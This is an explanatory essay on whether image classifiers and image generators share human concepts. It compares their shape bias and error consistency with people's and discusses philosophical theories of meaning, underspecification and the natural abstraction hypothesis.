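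Studies disagree on whether the wording of label descriptions affects CLIP's shape bias. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 57 per cent when they combined 80 descriptions of each label, and 80 per cent when they used only "A bad photo of a". Gavrikov and colleagues found about 60 per cent for all three wordings they tried, one of which was also a set of 80 descriptions. In Jaini and colleagues' test, the single description also lowered average accuracy on the 17 altered sets from 0.71 to 0.55, so the higher shape bias may partly reflect poorer recognition.

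Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the leading multimodal models of 2026 favour shape or texture. The nearest recent work, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), tests six smaller models on conflicts between words and images. Naming an object with a typical colour in the question, such as a banana shown in blue, made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. They still reported the unusual colour for 64 to 79 per cent of clear images. This agrees with the limited effect of prompts on shape bias, but it doesn't show whether newer models favour shape or texture.

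### Mistakes on the same images

If a model classifies images on the same basis as people, it should tend to find the same images difficult. Error consistency measures this by checking whether a model and a person get the same images right and wrong more often than chance would predict. If they have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of images that both get right or both get wrong is

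$p_{exp} = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)$

If $p_{obs}$ is the share actually observed, error consistency is

$\kappa = (p_{obs} - p_{exp}) / (1 - p_{exp})$

An error consistency ($\kappa$) of 1 means that a person and a model make mistakes on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. If each labels 80 of 100 images correctly, chance would make them both right or both wrong on 68 images. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84, $\kappa$ is $0.16/0.32$, or 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when accuracies are equal, the model would get this same score by copying half of the person's results and producing the rest independently.

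The table combines figures from Jaini et al. and Wolff et al. Accuracy and error consistency are averages over the sets of altered images, and the last figure for people is their consistency with one another.

| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
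| 22-billion-parameter transformer | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |

A model can have a human-like shape bias without making human-like mistakes. Parti has a shape bias of 92 per cent and CLIP has one of 57 per cent, but CLIP's mistakes match people's more closely. Imagen matches the human preference for shape, but its mistakes match people's much less closely than people's mistakes match each other's.

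Some of the gap could come from differences in accuracy. If a person gets 70 per cent of images right and a model gets 95 per cent right, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.22, even if the person also misses every image the model misses. Very accurate models can therefore have low error consistency. Among three versions of the 22-billion-parameter transformer, the most accurate had the lowest error consistency (0.20) and the least accurate had the highest (0.28).

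Blurring the images seems to make OpenCLIP struggle with more of the same images as people. Blur also lowers the model's accuracy to the human level, which could help to explain the better match, but CLIP, Stable Diffusion and Imagen also have accuracies close to people's, and none of them scores above 0.31 for its match with people. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur partly using these match scores, but a filter based directly on measurements of human vision worked almost as well, scoring 0.365.

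Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so small differences between models mean little. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of altered images, reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

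The networks in the 2021 study also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when their architectures and training goals differed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar images learn the same shortcuts. Some networks trained on much larger collections, including CLIP, made more human-like mistakes on sketches. But greater accuracy did not lead to more human-like mistakes across the 12 sets where the best models were more accurate than people.

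### Which objects seem alike, and which parts matter

Similarity judgements test how a model relates categories to one another. In an odd-one-out test, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. Researchers can work out a model's choice by finding the two objects that produce the most similar internal responses and taking the third as the odd one out.

Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that the training goal and data affect agreement with people more than architecture does. Mehta and Bonner's experiment fits this, since changing only the labels brought networks closer to human judgements. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Linhardt and colleagues, in which latent diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did. Stable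 Diffusion's 93 per cent shape bias is therefore weak evidence that its internal responses group objects as people do.

Image generators used as classifiers can also rely on the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared classifiers built from Stable Diffusion with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder. The diffusion classifiers were better at attaching a property to the right object, but they depended substantially more on the background. A model could use shape to classify an image of a cat with an elephant's texture as "cat" and still use the background to identify a cat in an ordinary photograph.

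The mixed networks of Chang Ortega and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they differ only in their training goal. The researchers compared the regions that most affected each network's answer with the parts of photographs that people had clicked on as most informative. The match was best at $\alpha = 0.3$ and got worse as generative training increased further, while shape bias kept rising. Methods for finding influential regions are imperfect, but the result suggests that a network's preference for shape can become more like people's even as it relies on different parts of the image than they do.

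## Whether agreeing on the examples means sharing the concept

A person and a network can agree on every photograph of a cat or an elephant in a training set and still disagree about a cat with elephant skin. This seems to show that they have different concepts of a cat. The argument has five steps:

1. The person and the network give the same labels to the training photographs.
2. Those photographs are only a small part of the extension of each concept.
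3. On some pictures outside the training set, the person and the network give different answers.
4. So either the network's category has a different extension from the person's concept, or the extensions are the same and one of the two has made a mistake.
5. Concepts with different extensions are different concepts. Unless someone has made a mistake, then, the person and the network don't share the concept.

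The cat with elephant skin is a weaker example for step 3 than it seems. Participants in the 2018 experiment had to choose one of 16 categories, and the researchers told them there was no right answer. Someone who clicked "cat" may have thought that the picture showed neither animal but looked more like a cat. Line drawings are clearer examples, because people readily accept a drawing of a cat as a picture of a cat, while networks often label it as something else. But it is also more natural to say of a clearer example that the network has made a mistake.

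### What a term picks out and how

The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from how the expression presents it. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but someone can understand both names without knowing that they refer to the same planet. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) draws a parallel distinction between a general term's meaning and its extension, the set of things it applies to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may have the same extension, since the same animals seem to have both organs, but they differ in meaning.

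If Quine's example is right, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to all the same existing animals. Elephant outlines and elephant skin, however, appear together only in the training photographs, and anyone with the right software can make a picture with one and not the other. "Sharing a concept" could therefore mean any of three things, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it |
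|---|---|
| The person and the network give the same answers on the training images | A training photograph that they label differently |
| They give the same answers on all images | Any image that they label differently, including an artificial one |
| The same attribute lies behind their answers | Evidence that they reach the same answers by different attributes |

A model and a person can give the same answers in every case while using different attributes. One program could identify equilateral triangles by measuring the sides and another by measuring the angles, and they would agree on every triangle because a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles. Using the same attribute doesn't guarantee agreement either, since two people can both recognise cats by their outline but disagree about whether a particular outline belongs to a cat or a small fox.

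### When a different answer is a mistake

People often misapply concepts that they share with others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. A network's label "cat" might refer to cats for the same reason. This is more plausible for a chatbot, which uses the word in sentences, than for a classifier, which outputs a list of scores that people match to words.

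If the network's answers alone determined what belongs in its category, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes this problem for the simple theory that a mental symbol means whatever causes it. If foxes in poor light sometimes cause the symbol for a dog, then the symbol means "dog or fox", and applying it to a fox is not a mistake. Similarly, if "elephant" means whatever makes a network answer "elephant", the cat with elephant skin belongs in the category.

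One response is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, which for a classifier might mean ordinary photographs. This doesn't determine whether the label "elephant" refers to the outline or the skin, because ordinary photographs of elephants show both. Artiga (2012) discusses Jesse Prinz's proposal that a concept can refer only to something that caused it to arise. This would exclude the cat with elephant skin, which had no part in the training, but it leaves the same problem, because elephant outlines and elephant skin were both in the training images from the start.

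Jerry Fodor's answer relies on which causes depend on which others. Foxes cause the dog symbol only because dogs do, so foxes would stop causing it if dogs did, but dogs could go on causing it if foxes stopped. Similarly, if elephants no longer produced the label "elephant", their skin couldn't produce it either, because elephants have that skin. But if the skin no longer produced the label, a network that also used outlines would still recognise many elephants, so on Fodor's account its label would refer to elephants rather than to their skin.

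A network that used only skin would recognise no elephants if skin stopped triggering the label, so the dependence would run both ways. On Fodor's approach, then, the label's meaning depends on which cues the network relies on, not on which cue prevails when they conflict. Even for the network that uses both cues, the approach has trouble ruling out the meaning "elephant outline or elephant skin", because elephants trigger the label only through one or the other.

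### The frog and the fly

Other philosophers determine meaning by biological function, which is what natural selection favoured a mechanism for doing. Their standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches and eats a fly. The signal in the frog's brain could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor imagined a place where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all such things are flies. Detecting either would have helped the frog equally there, so natural selection seems to give no reason to choose one meaning over the other.

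The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the main answers:

- Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal. The signal helped ancestral frogs to survive when it coincided with food, so it means "frog food".
- Karen Neander looks at what the visual system responds to. It can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. The signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing".
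- Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why these properties keep occurring together. The signal means "fly".
- Karl Bergman accepts that the meaning is indeterminate, and thinks this indeterminacy is mild, like vagueness, and need not spread to human beliefs. Bergman (2024) examines how much indeterminacy a theory of this kind can accept.

Some philosophers treat training as a network's counterpart to natural selection, since it keeps the internal states that help produce the right labels. The table applies each answer to a network that decides mainly by texture and labels the cat with elephant skin an elephant.

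| Account | Frog's signal | Network's label "elephant" | Its answer to the conflict image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever causes it | Whatever causes it | Correct, like every answer |
| Millikan | Frog food | An elephant, since the answer earned a low error when the photograph showed one | A mistake |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Elephant-skin pattern | Correct |
| Martínez | Fly | An elephant, the animal that has both the outline and the skin | A mistake |
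| Bergman | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Neither clearly right nor clearly wrong |

More conflict images would not settle this disagreement. Paul Pietroski describes a similar test in a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means that there are no predators nearby. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would eagerly go there, which suggests that the state means "red".

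Millikan accepts her theory's conclusion about the kimu, and distinguishes the properties that cause a state from those it represents. People can therefore agree that the kimu respond to red, and that a network responds to elephant skin, while disagreeing about what either state means. Neander's account seems more useful for predicting what a network will do with a new image, while Millikan's is more useful for deciding whether the answer was the one people wanted. On Millikan's account, the network could share the person's concept but be bad at recognising what falls under it, whereas on Neander's it has a different concept.

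*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract on what gives the internal states of AI models their meaning, rejects training history as the basis. It proposes "deployment functions", which come from what people design or use a system to do, even if those people don't understand how its parts work. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, so certain minerals in it had the function of forming structures that resist fracture, although no Roman knew about them.

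By this standard, if people use a network to count elephants in wildlife photographs, its label means "elephant". If a leather company used the same network to sort hides by pattern, the label would refer to the pattern. This makes sense for a tool, but it also means that a network can start or stop sharing a person's concept without any change in the network.

### What examples leave open

The difficulty also affects researchers who try to find concepts inside a network. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) describes labelled images as part of a concept's extension (the set of things it applies to), which doesn't determine the concept's meaning. The people who label the images also know, for example, that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Räz counts a network as having part of a concept's meaning if it represents some of these relations between concepts, and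 finds evidence that networks do.

It is hard to identify which concept a network represents. In network dissection, researchers find the image regions that most strongly activate a unit and compare them with regions that a program has labelled. Researchers used this method on a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, and identified one unit as an airplane detector. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the unit may instead detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The method also can't find a concept missing from the program's list of labels.

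Räz suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing them on artificial images. Conflict images and visual anagrams apply the same idea, since each rules out some of the alternative explanations that ordinary photographs leave open.

Quine raised the same problem for language. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that even if an AI system uses the same words as people, that doesn't show it means the same things by them. They cite a classifier that learned to associate the label "wolf" with the snow in the background.

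Quine's problem applies to people too, so it can't by itself show that people and networks have different concepts. Rane and colleagues think people can usually rely on one another because they have similar bodies and experiences and can correct misunderstandings in conversation. An ordinary image classifier has none of these. It can't explain that it applies a label to the skin, or be corrected by being told that the label applies to the whole animal.

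### Many models that fit equally well

Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

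One of their examples is an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a rate of about

$\beta - 1/D$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.4 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with 5 infectious days. But the standard epidemic model then predicts that infections will peak at about 48 per cent of the population in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

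D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images. The table shows how often two copies of the same network gave different answers. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

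| Test photographs | Two copies of ResNet-50 | Two copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all classes | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, only the classes in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Disagreements outside the training set are better evidence of different concepts when they are systematic. Counting every disagreement seems too strict, since two people also disagree about some pictures, and the 50 copies would then have 50 different sets of concepts. On ImageNet, the copies' accuracies varied about as much as they would if mistakes were scattered at random. On ObjectNet they varied more than that, so some copies really were better than others. People and standard networks also differ systematically on conflict images, and by much more than the copies differ from each other.

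D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which using the wrong attribute improves accuracy on the training data. In one such case, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so training any network for accuracy on those images would encourage it to use them. With underspecification, the data don't favour either attribute, and something else in the training procedure determines which one the network uses.

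Networks seem to prefer texture partly because some labels reward it and partly because others can be learned from either texture or shape. Detailed labels, such as dog breeds, reward attention to coats. Cats and elephants can be told apart nearly perfectly by either outline or skin, so the labels don't determine which one a network uses. Yet ImageNet networks mostly favour texture rather than varying at random, which suggests that shared features of their training, such as random cropping, push them in the same direction.

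Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately trained models to reach the same answers in different ways. For each image, a model's gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would most affect its answer. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two models, training adds the penalty

$\cos^2(g_1, g_2)$

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point along the same line. In a test with questions about photographs, three models gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the images. This is direct evidence that the same answers need not have the same basis.

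Teney and colleagues had to add a second penalty because two models could satisfy the first by responding differently only to pixel changes that never occur in natural images. Such models would agree on every real photograph. Whether they share a concept depends on whether the concept's extension includes images altered in those ways, and for ordinary concepts there may be no definite answer.

### Whether different learners converge

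Examples might determine concepts better than these arguments suggest if the world makes some concepts much more useful than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same abstractions. An abstraction is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction and discards the rest. For example, you can predict how a gear will turn its neighbours from its angle, without tracking its atoms. Many machine learning researchers similarly assume that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks, an assumption Freiesleben (2023) examines in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*.

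Texture preference looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis, and discussions in 2021 treated it as one. Sympathisers replied that networks learn from still photographs, whereas people see objects move and learn to see them in three dimensions. For a person facing a leaping tiger, its overall shape is more useful than the pattern of its fur. Cropping images during training strengthens this reply, because it often removes an object's outline. Another suggestion is that texture preference is an intermediate stage, and that more capable networks will develop more humanlike concepts.

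These replies are only partly successful. Networks trained on centre crops still relied more on texture than shape, so the choice of crop can't be the whole explanation. Movement isn't necessary for a shape bias either, since networks developed one from still photographs altered to simulate a child's developing eyesight. The strong shape bias of image generators fits the idea of an intermediate stage better, but training a ResNet-50 with captions and far more data did not raise its shape bias.

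A better defence of the hypothesis may be that classifiers don't need the natural abstraction. The concept of an elephant is useful because it connects the outline, the skin, the trunk and the behaviour. A classifier can succeed with only one of these, but an image generator has to fit them together. That would explain why shape bias rises with generative training. If so, convergence depends on what a learner has to do as well as on what it observes.

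The main claim of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, is that learners may converge on the same concepts only when they have similar data, goals and architectures. The essay compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both animals had to swim fast. Squid face many of the same pressures but have no backbone and evolved a different form.

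The essay's main example is work by Fort and colleagues on small image changes that mislead networks. People and a standard classifier both label a photograph "apple", but a barely visible change can make the classifier label it "toaster". Fort and colleagues trained networks to give consistent answers to the same image at several resolutions. Misleading these networks took changes that people could understand. For instance, an image of an elephant had to become greener and gain spikes before a network labelled it a dinosaur. The training photographs did not produce human-like categories until the network also had to handle several resolutions.

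In the discussion below the essay, one reader argued that the most important pressures, accurate prediction and efficient use of resources, are nearly universal. If so, the two hypotheses are closer than the essay suggests. Another reader pointed out that whether things form a group depends on the measure of similarity. Two colours can be close by one measure and far apart by another. The cat with elephant skin, for example, belongs with cats by outline and with elephants by surface. A third reader replied that information theory can identify some structure without choosing a measure of similarity in advance. A network trained on labels may still not learn that structure.

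The essay uses moral concepts as one example of why the difference between the two hypotheses matters. If an AI system's concept of "good" matches the human one only in familiar situations, the two concepts could diverge when people give the system more responsibility. Rane and colleagues raise a related concern, arguing that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They propose aiming for conversation with an AI system to work as well as conversation between people. They add that similar internal representations are useful evidence but don't guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. Image classifiers show that agreement on familiar examples is weak evidence that moral concepts will continue to match, though they can't show whether those concepts will diverge.

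### Objections about shape and texture

People use texture too. They recognised nearly all the plain texture photographs in 2018, so we shouldn't conclude that a person's concept of an elephant is only a shape. People and networks differ mainly in which cue they prioritise when shape and texture conflict. This weakens the claim that they use different attributes, but the argument from different answers doesn't depend on it.

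The ImageNet labels may also be partly about texture. Brain coral and stone walls have typical surfaces but no typical outline, and some dog breeds differ mainly in their coats. A network that uses texture for these classes may have learned exactly what the labels mean. Teney and colleagues similarly note that the right attribute depends on the task, and that colour or texture can be sensible for traffic signs or medical images. The objection is much weaker for cats and elephants. The workers who checked the photographs had to decide whether each contained the animal. Texture is evidence that it does, but it isn't part of what the label means, since a hairless cat is still a cat.

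Reliance on an attribute is also a matter of degree, so it is too simple to attribute each answer to shape or texture alone. In the weighted rule for cats and elephants, a small change in the weights can reverse the answer to a conflict image. Two classifiers could therefore give opposite answers even though they use both cues in nearly the same way. It makes more sense to ask how much their use of the cues differs, and to compare that with the variation between people. Even if the 2018 test exaggerates the human preference for shape, the gap between ResNet-50 and people was far larger than the variation between individual people.

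Local shape is harder to separate from texture. If Burgert and colleagues are right that standard networks rely on the shape of small parts, then people and networks both use shape, but at different scales. Whether this counts as the same attribute depends on how finely we divide attributes, and the images don't determine that. The visual anagrams partly avoid the problem because they change how the pieces are arranged, so no one has to classify the pieces as shape or texture. ResNet-50 did far worse than people on that test, whether we call the cues it used shape or texture.
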